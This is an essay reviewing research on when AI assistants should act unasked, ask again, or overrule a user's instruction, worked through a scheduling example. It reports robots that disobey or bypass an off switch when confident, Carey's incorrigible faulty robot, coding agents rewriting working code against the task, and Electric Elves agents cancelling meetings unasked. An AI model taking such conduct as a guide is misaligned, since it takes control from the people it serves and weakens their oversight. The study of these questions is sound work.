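Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested calculated thresholds with both calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts, using an assistant that decides when to offer help. It estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer, and it speaks up when:

probability of accepting ≥ F / (F + probability of need × M)

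Here *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from missing a chance to help. If *M* is twice *F* and the user has a 90% chance of needing help, the assistant should offer it when the user is at least 36% likely to accept. If the chance of need is only 20%, the assistant should offer help only when the user is at least 71% likely to accept.

When Fu and colleagues used a model they had not specially trained or calibrated, the calculated thresholds did worse than a fixed threshold of 0.5. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the share of offers that were right with the share of good opportunities the assistant took. The fixed threshold scored 81% and the formula scored 70%. A simpler version of the formula, based on costs alone, scored 47% because it missed most of the opportunities. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to poor calibration.

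The full system, trained on selected examples and then calibrated, scored 87%. Calibration added only about 1.5 points, so training seems to have mattered much more. The test used just 233 short recordings of people coding, writing and going about daily life, and three language models voted on which offers were right. Their verdicts matched those of human volunteers about 89% of the time. The result still suggests checking the forecasts first and using a round number as the threshold until they are reliable.

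Estimating need separately from acceptance also reduced false alarms, from about 62% of the system's offers when it used acceptance alone to 23% when it used both. Fu and colleagues explain that people often accept suggestions that are helpful but badly timed.

Their system also runs a slower round of reasoning to check the estimated chance of acceptance when it is within 0.1 of the threshold. This happened in about 11% of cases and raised F1 from 83% to 88%. By that rule, Dana's assistant needn't recheck a forecast of 0.635, which is well away from both 0.23 and 0.89, but it should recheck one of 0.85.

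Fu and colleagues treat the costs as constant, which they admit is unrealistic because missing a chance to help does more harm as a deadline approaches. If Dana wants to withdraw, waiting might be worth 0.4 on Wednesday morning but only 0.1 by Thursday lunchtime, when her colleagues have less time to rearrange things. If nothing else changes, the ask threshold falls from 0.23 to 0.16.

### Where the forecast comes from

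*Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that an assistant should take more initiative when a probability comes from a long record of the individual's behaviour than when an equally high one comes mainly from other people's. For example, a home assistant might adjust the lights by itself if it has often seen what this person likes in the same situation, but only suggest the change the first time the situation arises.

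Horvitz's rule, in which only the probability matters, still holds for a single decision. If two forecasts of 0.9 are both calibrated and the assistant will never face the same choice again, it should do the same thing in both cases.

The difference appears when the choice comes up repeatedly. Suppose one assistant has asked Dana about 100 past reviews, and she wanted to withdraw from 90 of them for reasons that changed each time. Another assistant has no record of her, but knows that nine in ten users always want to withdraw from such reviews and the rest never do. Both put the wish forecast at 0.9. Using the utilities above, either assistant would expect a total utility of 9 from withdrawing her from all of the next ten reviews.

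The assistant that knows only about other users can do better by asking once. The first review is then worth 0.895, and once the assistant knows which kind of person Dana is, it can get the other nine right, for a total of 9.895. Asking once doesn't help the assistant with the long record, because it can infer little about the next review from Dana's answer about this one. The first assistant could also act and learn which kind of person she is from a complaint, but only if she notices the mistake and says something. If she doesn't, it makes the same mistake ten times, and all such mistakes affect the users who least resemble the average.

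An and colleagues make a related distinction between preferences the assistant has too little data about and preferences that vary. Asking more helps when data is missing, but if Dana sometimes likes morning meetings and sometimes doesn't, with no pattern, more questions will only annoy her. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant then stop looking for a single preference and either choose whichever acceptable option is easiest to reverse or ask only when a lot depends on the answer.

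They haven't tested any of this with users. Their proposal also requires an assistant to identify why it is uncertain, which is harder than producing a probability. A designer could start with a cruder rule, such as requiring a minimum number of Dana's own past answers before the assistant may act on a forecast about her. With eight answers the assistant would ask, and with 100 it could use the ordinary threshold for acting.

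### Preparing without interrupting

An assistant can also prepare useful work without acting on it or telling anyone. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, a system that uses the time between a user's requests to prepare for the next ones. It can then send a notification, save the material for a later reply, or store it silently.

One ProAct example is close to Dana's. A user asks for a project review at 10 am the next day. ProAct predicts that the user may need slides, a summary of risks and an agenda, and rates each idea out of 100 for relevance, how much information is missing, how much the work would add, and timeliness. The slides get 95, 80, 90 and 95, for an average of 90. ProAct works immediately only on ideas that average at least 60, so it starts on the slides.

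Whether to interrupt the user is a separate calculation:

notification score = estimated value − estimated cost of interrupting + 50

ProAct notifies the user about material that scores above 40, but if several items qualify at once, it sends only the highest-scoring one. The slides have a value of 88 and a cost of 22, which gives them the maximum score of 100, so ProAct sends them. It holds the risk summary, which scores 76, for a later reply. The agenda has a value of 45 and a cost of 60, which gives it a score of 35, so ProAct stores it without notifying the user.

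The cut-off of 40 looks too low. An item scores 50 when its value equals the harm done by interrupting, so at 40 ProAct may interrupt someone even when it estimates that this will do more harm than good. Under Horvitz's rule, the cut-off should be 50.

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on 200 invented scenarios with simulated users. It reduced the average number of questions users had to ask from 9.1 to 8.1, while background searching without predictions reduced it only to 9.0. ProAct met 703 of 1,572 predictable needs (45%) before the user asked. In three of the 40 subject areas, users needed slightly more turns with ProAct to get everything essential. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that preparation can backfire when the system pushes material of little value. None of their seven main measures penalizes interruptions, so the results are better evidence about the preparation than about the decision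 to notify.

Dana's assistant could prepare for both outcomes without telling her, gathering last quarter's figures in case she attends and drafting an apology in case she doesn't. But it has to read her mail to write the apology, which intrudes on her privacy even if she never sees the draft.

Some designers let an assistant only prepare until the user agrees to more. In the assistant described in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), one component watches what the user does, with tools that can only read information, and either keeps watching or proposes a task. A separate component carries out the task, but only after the user accepts the proposal. In Horvitz's terms, this sets the act threshold above 1, so no predicted probability is high enough for the assistant to act without asking. Once the user agrees, the second component works alone until it finishes or finds the task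 impossible, so the proposal must make clear what the user is agreeing to.

### Whether acting unasked is wrong in itself

The main objection to all these calculations is that they count only results. Suppose the wish forecast is 0.95, the assistant withdraws Dana's acceptance, and she did want to withdraw. This outcome scores 1 in her table, the highest possible value. She might still object that the assistant spoke to her colleagues in her name without her permission, and that guessing right doesn't excuse it.

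One reply is to count the wrong as a loss. If acting unasked loses Dana 0.05 whatever she wanted, the act threshold rises from 0.89 to 0.95. If it loses her 0.1, the threshold reaches 1, so no uncertain forecast can justify acting while asking is possible. A loss this small is enough because asking gives up only 0.1 when she wants to withdraw. Anyone who thinks that acting without permission is even slightly wrong should therefore conclude that the assistant should ask whenever asking gives up this little.

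The other reply is a fixed prohibition. Tang and colleagues argue that a lack of permission can't simply be weighed against an action's estimated benefit, because a large enough estimate would outweigh it. Their assistant keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for which purposes and until when. Only explicit, verified consent can add to the record, so Dana's habits don't count as permission, just as they don't under agency law, and neither does her past acceptance of similar help. The assistant first rules out every action that the record doesn't allow or that carries too high a risk of severe harm, then compares the value of the rest. It may still ask for permission.

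The two approaches differ when asking is difficult or the stakes seem high. With a cost of 0.1 and no way to ask, the threshold for withdrawing is 0.69, so a confident assistant would withdraw unless the prohibition applied. The prohibition seems better for actions that affect other people, because the assistant estimates the benefit itself, and the permission is meant to guard against the assistant's mistakes. If it badly overestimates how much Dana wants to withdraw, it will also overestimate the benefit of ignoring the cost.

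But a ban on everything unasked would be absurd, since nobody needs to authorise LookOut to show them their own calendar. It would also burden people who don't want to decide. Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that people sometimes prefer to let others choose for them, and that forcing them to choose can be paternalistic. He thinks whether to require a choice depends largely on the effort of deciding and the harm from mistakes, which is close to Horvitz's approach. He adds that people can also learn from choosing and develop their own preferences, a benefit that a table like Dana's leaves out.

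Sunstein also surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 500 Americans about "predictive shopping", in which a seller sends goods before the customer has chosen them. The margin of error was 4.5 percentage points. In each case, customers could return the goods for a refund or leave the programme.

| Goods | Would sign up | Would approve of it without their consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books the seller knows they would buy | 41% | 29% |
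| Household goods, when a home monitor detects they have run out | 38% | 31% |

The question about books is a good test of the objection because it assumes that the seller's prediction is correct. Even so, 71% disapproved of a seller who sent and charged for the books without consent. But 59% wouldn't have signed up for the service anyway, so the missing consent seems to account for about 12 of those 71 points. For household goods the gap is about 7 points, which isn't far outside the margin of error. The comparison is also imperfect because one question was about what people would do and the other was about what they would approve of.

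The surveys give the objection some support, but they also show that people disagree about it. Nearly a third approved of charges they hadn't agreed to. In a smaller, informal survey of university students, 69% approved of buying household staples automatically without consent. People may care less about choosing soap than about choosing books, though not everyone sees household shopping as a chore. Dayton Daily News' *Thoughts on predictive shopping?* reports that the *Forbes* writer Evan Selinger disliked the idea and defended writing shopping lists, even though it can be a hassle.

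These answers are from 2014, when few people had used software that could shop for them, and attitudes may have changed. *Worse Than Human?* found that people often preferred an algorithm to a human when the algorithm brought benefits such as lower costs. But its experiments compared the two as decision-makers and didn't cover whether either should act without permission.

Better predictions would not settle the matter either. *Affording Choice*, a review in New Rambler Review, argues that Sunstein is far too cautious about letting predictions set people's defaults. Sunstein worries that choices based on past behaviour will give people more of the same, and the review suggests building some variety into the predictions. That might well produce better books, but it wouldn't satisfy a customer who objects to paying for any book they didn't order.

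People differ too much for a single threshold for acting unasked to suit everyone. A threshold high enough for the 71% who object would deny the other 29% a service they would accept, while a lower one would let the seller charge people who object. Asking each customer once for standing permission avoids most of this, because people who like the service answer only one question and the rest are never charged for it.

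Dana's assistant can do the same. Until she gives it standing permission to withdraw her from meetings, its 0.89 threshold for acting has no effect, and a forecast of 0.95 is a reason to ask her. After that, the threshold determines which meetings the assistant may withdraw her from without asking.

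## Deciding whether a forecast may overrule an instruction

Suppose Dana messages a friend that she can't face another review. Her assistant reads the message, and its wish forecast for withdrawing rises to 0.8. On Wednesday morning it asks whether to keep the meeting, and she replies, "Keep it." Agency law would now give the assistant no authority to withdraw, but a designer who works only with probabilities might still wonder whether a high enough forecast could outweigh her answer.

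### Her answer as evidence

People sometimes say "keep it" without meaning it, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Suppose Dana says it 95% of the time when she wants to keep a meeting and 10% of the time when she would rather withdraw. In 1,000 cases like this one, she would want to withdraw in 800 and would still say "keep it" in 80 of those. She would want to keep the meeting in the other 200 and would say so in 190. She would therefore say "keep it" in 270 cases and want to withdraw in 80 of them, so her answer lowers the forecast that she wants to withdraw from 0.8 to about 0.30.

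The forecast would have had to start much higher to stay above the act threshold. Her answer is 9.5 times as likely if she wants to keep the meeting, so it divides the odds that she wants to withdraw by 9.5. The act threshold calculated earlier was 0.89 (more exactly 0.895), or odds of 8.5 to 1. The odds before she spoke would therefore have to be about 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988.

A forecast of 0.988 allows for only one mistake in about 80 such forecasts. To show with 95% confidence that its forecasts at this level were that accurate, the assistant would need about 250 correct ones in a row, and very few people will ever answer that many questions about whether they wanted to leave a meeting.

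The result depends on how reliably Dana says what she wants:

| How often she says "keep it" when she would rather withdraw | Forecast after she says it, starting from 0.8 | Starting forecast needed to stay above the act threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.988 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.93 |

Dana accepts invitations out of politeness to the organiser, but she has much less reason to be polite to her own software. Her politeness is therefore a weak reason to use the bottom row.

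*HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system for language-model agents that treats the user's current request as one more piece of evidence about their preferences, along with everything they have said and done before. The system outperformed other memory systems on two benchmarks. In the paper's example, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand, so the history fills a gap in the request. If the user had asked for Penfolds by name, the same approach could lead an agent to buy something else.

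### Assistance games

The usual theory behind this approach is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game between a person and a robot, meaning any machine that acts for the person. Both score points according to the person's reward function. If the person wants coffee every morning, for example, the robot's goal is for that person to have coffee, not to get coffee for itself. Only the person knows the reward function, so the robot starts with a probability for each one the person might have and revises these probabilities as it watches what the person does.

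The person and the robot both gain when the robot learns what the person wants, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. She values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, so if she were working alone, she would make two staples. A robot that knew nothing about her preferences would infer from this that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own two items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

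People choose what to tell an assistant partly with its reaction in mind, so an instruction is usually better evidence than behaviour the assistant observes. Dana missed eight meetings for reasons unrelated to informing her assistant, but she said "Keep it" only to tell the assistant what to do.

Finding the best strategy in an assistance game takes a great deal of computation. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the first method to work at scale was AssistanceZero, which gave effective help in a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals.

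### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to work out when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person allow or stop it. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6. If they choose wrongly at a rate *e*, they stop some good actions and allow some bad ones:

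value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

Deferring is therefore better than acting as long as *e* is below 0.4.

That limit is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. When gains and losses are the same size and the robot has a probability *p* above one half that the action is good, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and deferring is worth *p* − *e*, where *e* is the person's error rate. The robot should defer if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would by acting. At *p* = 0.9, this requires the person's error rate to be below 10%, and at *p* = 0.99, below 1%.

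Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does better by bypassing a fully rational person, however confident it is. But if the robot is certain what the person wants, any chance of human error is a reason to bypass them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms, for several models of human error, that a robot without uncertainty won't leave the decision to an imperfect human.

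Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child turn it off. But Dana is the best judge of whether she wants to attend a review, and a designer would need unusual evidence to assume that she is wrong about this more often than the software is.

A robot designed to be more uncertain than the evidence warrants accepts correction more readily but is less useful. The original result also assumes that asking has no downside. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, the robot should stop asking even a faultless person once *p* is above 0.9. The result further assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from their decision to allow or stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch,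 consult those sources and then decide for itself. Dana's mailbox is such a source for her assistant.

### When disobedience pays

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue for letting a robot disobey in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They compare a robot that always follows orders with one that estimates the person's preferences from all their orders so far and then does whatever is best according to that estimate. They define obedience as the probability that a robot follows an order, and autonomy advantage as how much more the person gains, on average, than if the robot had obeyed.

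If the person never makes mistakes, the best inferring robot always obeys. If they do make mistakes, it does better than an obedient robot, but only by sometimes disobeying. Suppose Dana has turned down 30 breakfast meetings and then, while clearing a long list of invitations, accepts one for 7 am. An obedient assistant sends the acceptance, while an inferring one might correctly treat it as a slip. The more careless the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain, although careless orders take longer to learn from. Over time, the robot obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

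People also struggle to put their general preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, report an experiment in which 267 people chose between the lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of a person's later choices from their past choices and 71% from their written instructions. Just two past choices were as useful as the instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the past choices, which suggests that people had trouble writing their own.

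This is some support for following Dana's habits rather than a general rule she wrote about meetings, though the average gap is small and the instructions worked better for about a quarter of the participants. The experiment doesn't support following her habits over her reply about Thursday, "Keep it". Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person chose when they saw the actual pair of lotteries. Dana's reply is also a choice about the actual case, so by this standard it is what an assistant should be trying to predict.

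Developers also influence whether an assistant follows instructions or past choices. When the two led to different predictions, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Milli and colleagues' argument for disobedience requires the robot to have a correct model of the person. Suppose Dana's assistant tracks each meeting's topic, length and organiser, but doesn't know that a new colleague is presenting on Thursday and that Dana wants to support them. The meeting is worthless to her by every measure the assistant tracks. No preference it can represent would explain her reply, "Keep it", so it treats the reply as a mistake.

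In the simulations, each action had ten features that might matter to the person. Robots whose models lacked some of these features obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but eventually gained the full advantage over a robot that always obeyed. A designer who doesn't know whether something matters to Dana should therefore include it in the model.

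How a robot estimates a person's preferences also affects whether it obeys. Milli and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood, which chooses the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, regardless of what the robot expected beforehand. If any robot that infers preferences would follow a person's first order, a robot using maximum likelihood will too. Given Dana's single reply, an assistant using this method would ignore the 0.8 and keep the meeting, because she is much more likely to say "keep it" if she means it than if she doesn't.

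They also propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their test. For each order, the robot checks whether it would have followed it if that had been the first one it received. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts to use its own judgement. Otherwise its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. When the model was missing features, robots with this safeguard did better than robots without it, and they did no worse when the model was complete.

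*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a faulty robot could pass this test. Suppose a bug in the assistant's software records "decline" and "propose another time" as the same action. During the trial, Dana keeps proposing other times and the assistant predicts this perfectly, but when the trial ends, it starts declining her meetings.

Carey objects more broadly that the guarantees about deference assume the robot's probabilities are right, but people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong. In one of Carey's games, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function in 10% of cases. In half of those, the robot takes an action that loses the person 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2. Telling the robot to shut down doesn't help, because nothing it could learn from the order would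 change its choice. If the programmers instead make it obey every shutdown order regardless of its calculations, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. Even this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the off switch works.

Carey therefore wants a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly. For Dana, this could be a few lines of code that block any withdrawal from a meeting she has said to keep, whatever the forecast. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a related approach. The agent considers its task only after satisfying higher-priority safety rules, so its deference doesn't depend on uncertainty.

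A robot can be impossible to correct even without a bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. The person can place a block at the side or on top. Someone building shape A would have to choose the side, but someone building shape B could choose either, so choosing the side only doubles the robot's odds on A. If the robot started with more than a two-thirds probability on B, its estimate still favors B and it finishes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top doesn't help either, so the person cannot get shape A. Dana's assistant would be in the same position if its forecast started above 0.988, because one "Keep it" could not stop it from withdrawing.

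Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves knowing how it will interpret them. Someone who wanted B would place the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean A. An assistant could interpret Dana's answer the same way. She knows the assistant might withdraw if she doesn't object, so she is unlikely to say "Keep it" carelessly.

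Language models can also give a user's words too little weight. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested assistants that store memories of their users, and found that the models gave much more attention to those memories than to the user's current question, and retrieved some that were completely irrelevant. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored chat assistants on leaving important decisions to the user. The overall mean score was 39.2%, with Anthropic's models averaging 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Typically, a model hesitated to decide but then recommended an option anyway. Those models are now more than a year old, and recommending an option is much milder than overruling someone.

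### Outdated orders

An instruction can also be wrong because the world has changed since someone gave it. Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which read a file of project instructions at the start of each session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never been changed after they were added.

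Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. They had Claude Code and Codex CLI add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

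Claude Code didn't obviously do anything wrong. A team might have written the rule because it wanted to change the code, and the agent couldn't tell whether the rule or the code was out of date. Following the file and reporting the conflict was reasonable when it had nobody to ask. Rewriting working code that the task didn't require it to touch was much riskier.

The researchers then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agents to follow the code when it conflicted with the documentation and to report any inconsistencies. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. The agents were still following instructions, but they now had one that covered the conflict. Dana could similarly tell her assistant, "If my notes disagree with the calendar, use the calendar and tell me," so that it wouldn't have to ask her about every small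 discrepancy.

Outdated instructions don't always cause trouble. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents used an outdated command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80, but never used an outdated file location in 84 runs. In those 84 runs, they found the right file within two steps, so they didn't need to check the old location.

An assistant may also apply an old preference too widely. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes how a preference for fast checkout can gradually become permission to skip confirming a purchase. It also points out that benchmarks reward agents for following stored preferences more closely, and that none rewards them for correctly declining to apply a lapsed one.

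An assistant should be especially cautious about deciding that an instruction no longer matters. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) discusses agents that do simple sums themselves when their instructions require them to use a calculator tool. The designer may have wanted a record of every calculation, and the agent can't tell that from the sum, even though skipping the tool can look like an improvement when the answer is right. The paper suggests separating mandatory rules from optional guidance so that agents don't have to guess which is which.

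### Decisions are not just data

Treating "Keep it" only as evidence of what Dana wanted also misses that she was making a decision about the meeting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this point about assistance games: "A mandate is not only an inferred preference."

The difference matters most when the forecast is very high. Suppose the assistant had started at 0.999. The forecast would still be 0.99 after one "Keep it" and would fall to 0.92 after a second, so the assistant would withdraw. She would have to say it three times to bring the forecast below the act threshold, and that would work only if the assistant counted each reply as independent evidence. If it assumed she was repeating the same mistake, further replies would not change the forecast.

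Dana would then lose control of her own calendar, and she might not know it. She can't see the forecast, so she couldn't tell in advance whether the assistant would follow an instruction. Even if the assistant were right more often than she was, she would have good reason to want one whose behaviour she could rely on.

The assistant may still have to interpret her words, but working out which decision she made is different from replacing it with its own.

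### Asking again

If the assistant has learned nothing new since Dana replied, it should do as she said. At a forecast of 0.30, leaving her acceptance in place is worth about 0.82 on the utilities used earlier, and withdrawing it is worth 0.30. Asking again would be worth 0.86 if a second question bothered her no more than the first, but it would probably bother her more because she has just answered. If the added annoyance lowers that value by 0.1, to 0.76, the assistant should keep her acceptance in place without asking.

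Suppose an hour later the organiser drops Dana's item from the agenda, and the forecast rises to 0.6. Obeying her earlier reply is worth 0.64 and overruling it is worth 0.60. Asking again is worth 0.78, even after deducting the extra 0.1. This assumes her second answer is always right, but if she answered wrongly 10% of the time, asking again would still be worth 0.70. Asking again remains the best option until her error rate reaches about 18%.

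Asking is so valuable here because Dana and the assistant know different things. She knows why she wanted to attend, and it knows that the agenda has changed. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study this situation with an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

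| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to agree only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So deferring every time isn't always best, even with a perfectly rational user. But if the assistant can say which code it has and then let the user decide, the average is 2, because the user blocks both bad combinations.

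This supports asking Dana again, provided the assistant tells her what has changed. "Your item is no longer on the agenda. Do you still want to go?" gives her a reason to reconsider, which "Are you sure?" doesn't. Garber and colleagues also found that it is sometimes best for an assistant to defer less when communication is limited, so a brief alert may not be enough when the facts are complicated.

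*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, treats contradictory instructions in a similar way. An agent passes if it explains the contradiction and asks for clarification. It fails if it ignores one of the requirements or resolves the conflict without telling the user.

Asking again doesn't work if Dana can't answer in time. Suppose she has told the assistant never to cancel a bank card without asking, and someone else starts using her card while she is on a flight. The assistant could freeze the card, which limits the damage, stays within her rule and is easy for her to reverse.

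Asking Dana again may not work if her second answer would rest on the same mistake as her first. Suppose a caller posing as her bank has persuaded her to transfer her savings. The assistant should tell her why it suspects fraud, but she may believe the caller and insist. It could then decline to make the transfer and tell her so. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) accepts that machines sometimes need to refuse orders, but argues that people must be able to override the refusal in at least some situations. Dana could still make the transfer herself, unless the assistant locked her out of her account.

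Asking Dana repeatedly can also wear her down or lead her to answer by mistake. Suppose she wants to keep the meeting but has a 5% chance of mistakenly saying "withdraw" each time she is asked. If the assistant asks five times, there is about a 23% chance that she will say it at least once. An assistant that stops asking as soon as it gets the answer it predicted will often act on a mistake. It should ask again only when it has something new to tell her.

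## Acting when the principal does not answer and others are waiting

Asking Dana again won't help if she doesn't reply. Suppose her assistant asked on Wednesday morning whether to keep the review, and she still hasn't answered by 2 pm on Thursday. Her four colleagues will soon leave for the meeting room, so the assistant can't keep waiting without affecting them.

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem with Electric Elves, a team of software assistants they built and used themselves. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes its use by ten members of a research group from June to December 2000.

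### A five-minute limit

Each user had an agent named Friday that ran day and night. It rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. It sent questions to the user's workstation, handheld organiser or mobile phone, and a GPS unit helped it locate the user. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time.

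At first, Friday learned from examples. Whenever it faced a decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether they wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it built two decision trees, which are branching series of tests that each end in a verdict. One predicted what the user would choose, and the other whether the user wanted to be asked.

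Early tests went well, but when the second tree told Friday to ask, it waited for an answer however long that took. Colleagues turned up at the meeting room and sat there with no word from the missing person's agent. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock it still failed badly, in ways that included these four:

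- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when he didn't answer in time.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

In the first case, Friday had drawn too broad a rule from a few examples. The trees also left out how much harm a mistake would do, so Friday could treat a meeting with the director like any meeting its user had been happy to cancel.

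Friday cancelled the research meeting because of the time limit. It had asked Pynadath first because it had learned not to make that decision alone. Five minutes without a reply gave it no new information about what Pynadath wanted, but it cancelled the meeting anyway. The same limit contributed to Tambe's unwanted presentation, along with another rule learned from too few examples.

Five minutes was also far too short for most questions. Scerri and colleagues estimate that users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld, and two days to decide about a presentation. If a reply is equally likely in every minute, as they assume, 63% of replies from a workstation arrive within five minutes, compared with 8% from a handheld and less than 0.2% of those about presentations.

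The 50 delays had a different cause. Friday correctly applied a rule it had learned each time, and each delay was only five minutes. But it chose each one without taking into account the earlier delays or the nuisance to everyone else. Together the delays came to about four hours, and they bothered people repeatedly, whereas a single long delay would have bothered them only once.

### Planning for no reply

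The researchers replaced the trees with "transfer-of-control strategies", which are planned sequences in which the agent can hand a decision to someone, take it back, or change the arrangements to buy time. For example, Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if it hears nothing, and decide for itself only if there is still no reply.

The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, when a reply is likely to arrive, and how much harm it does to keep people waiting. For a strategy of asking and then deciding at time *T* if there is no reply, it is:

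value = sum over t before T of P(reply at t) × [U(t) − W(t)] + P(no reply by T) × [A(T) − W(T)]

*U* is the expected value of the user's decision, *A* is the expected value of the agent's, and *W* is the harm done by waiting for the user to decide. Postponing a meeting does a fixed amount of harm, but it also makes *W* grow more slowly. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, waiting a few more minutes does only as much harm as it would have done 15 minutes earlier, when the room was empty.

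The assistant should stop waiting when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds how much better the user's decision would be than its own. Suppose Dana's decision would be 0.25 better than her assistant's, and each minute her colleagues wait does 0.03 of harm on the same scale. If she is at her desk and takes five minutes to answer on average, waiting for her will do about 0.15 of harm, so the assistant should wait. If she only has her phone and takes an hour on average, waiting will do about 1.8 of harm, so the assistant should decide at once.

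If the harm grows at a constant rate and a reply stays equally likely, this comparison gives the same result after ten minutes as after one. A time limit makes sense only if something changes, for instance if the harm grows faster as more people arrive, or if a long silence suggests that Dana has left her desk.

Postponing is most useful when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. If Dana is on a plane, a postponement annoys people and she still won't answer, while if she is reading her messages, she will probably answer in time without one.

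### How Friday chose a strategy

Users move around, so the best strategy can change from minute to minute. Friday handled this with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and the reward or penalty for each step. Standard software then finds the action for each situation that gives the best average total over this and later steps.

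The version for meetings had 2,800 situations, which varied by details such as the user's location, the time left before the meeting and whether the user had replied. Friday gained points if the meeting went ahead and more if its user attended. It lost points for keeping people waiting, contacting its user and rearranging the meeting. The penalty for a fourth postponement was infinite, so Friday would never make one.

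The researchers also calculated the value of some simple strategies (higher is better, and the units are arbitrary):

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
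| Large meeting, passive participant, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10^17 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from an assumption that the harm of waiting grows exponentially, not from measurement, so the comparisons among the other strategies are more informative. Asking first nearly triples the value when the user is in the office, but adds nothing when the user is away and has only a small role in a large meeting.

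Over the seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delay decisions itself. The agents also held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings. They picked the presenter themselves in five of the seven auctions, and a person stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

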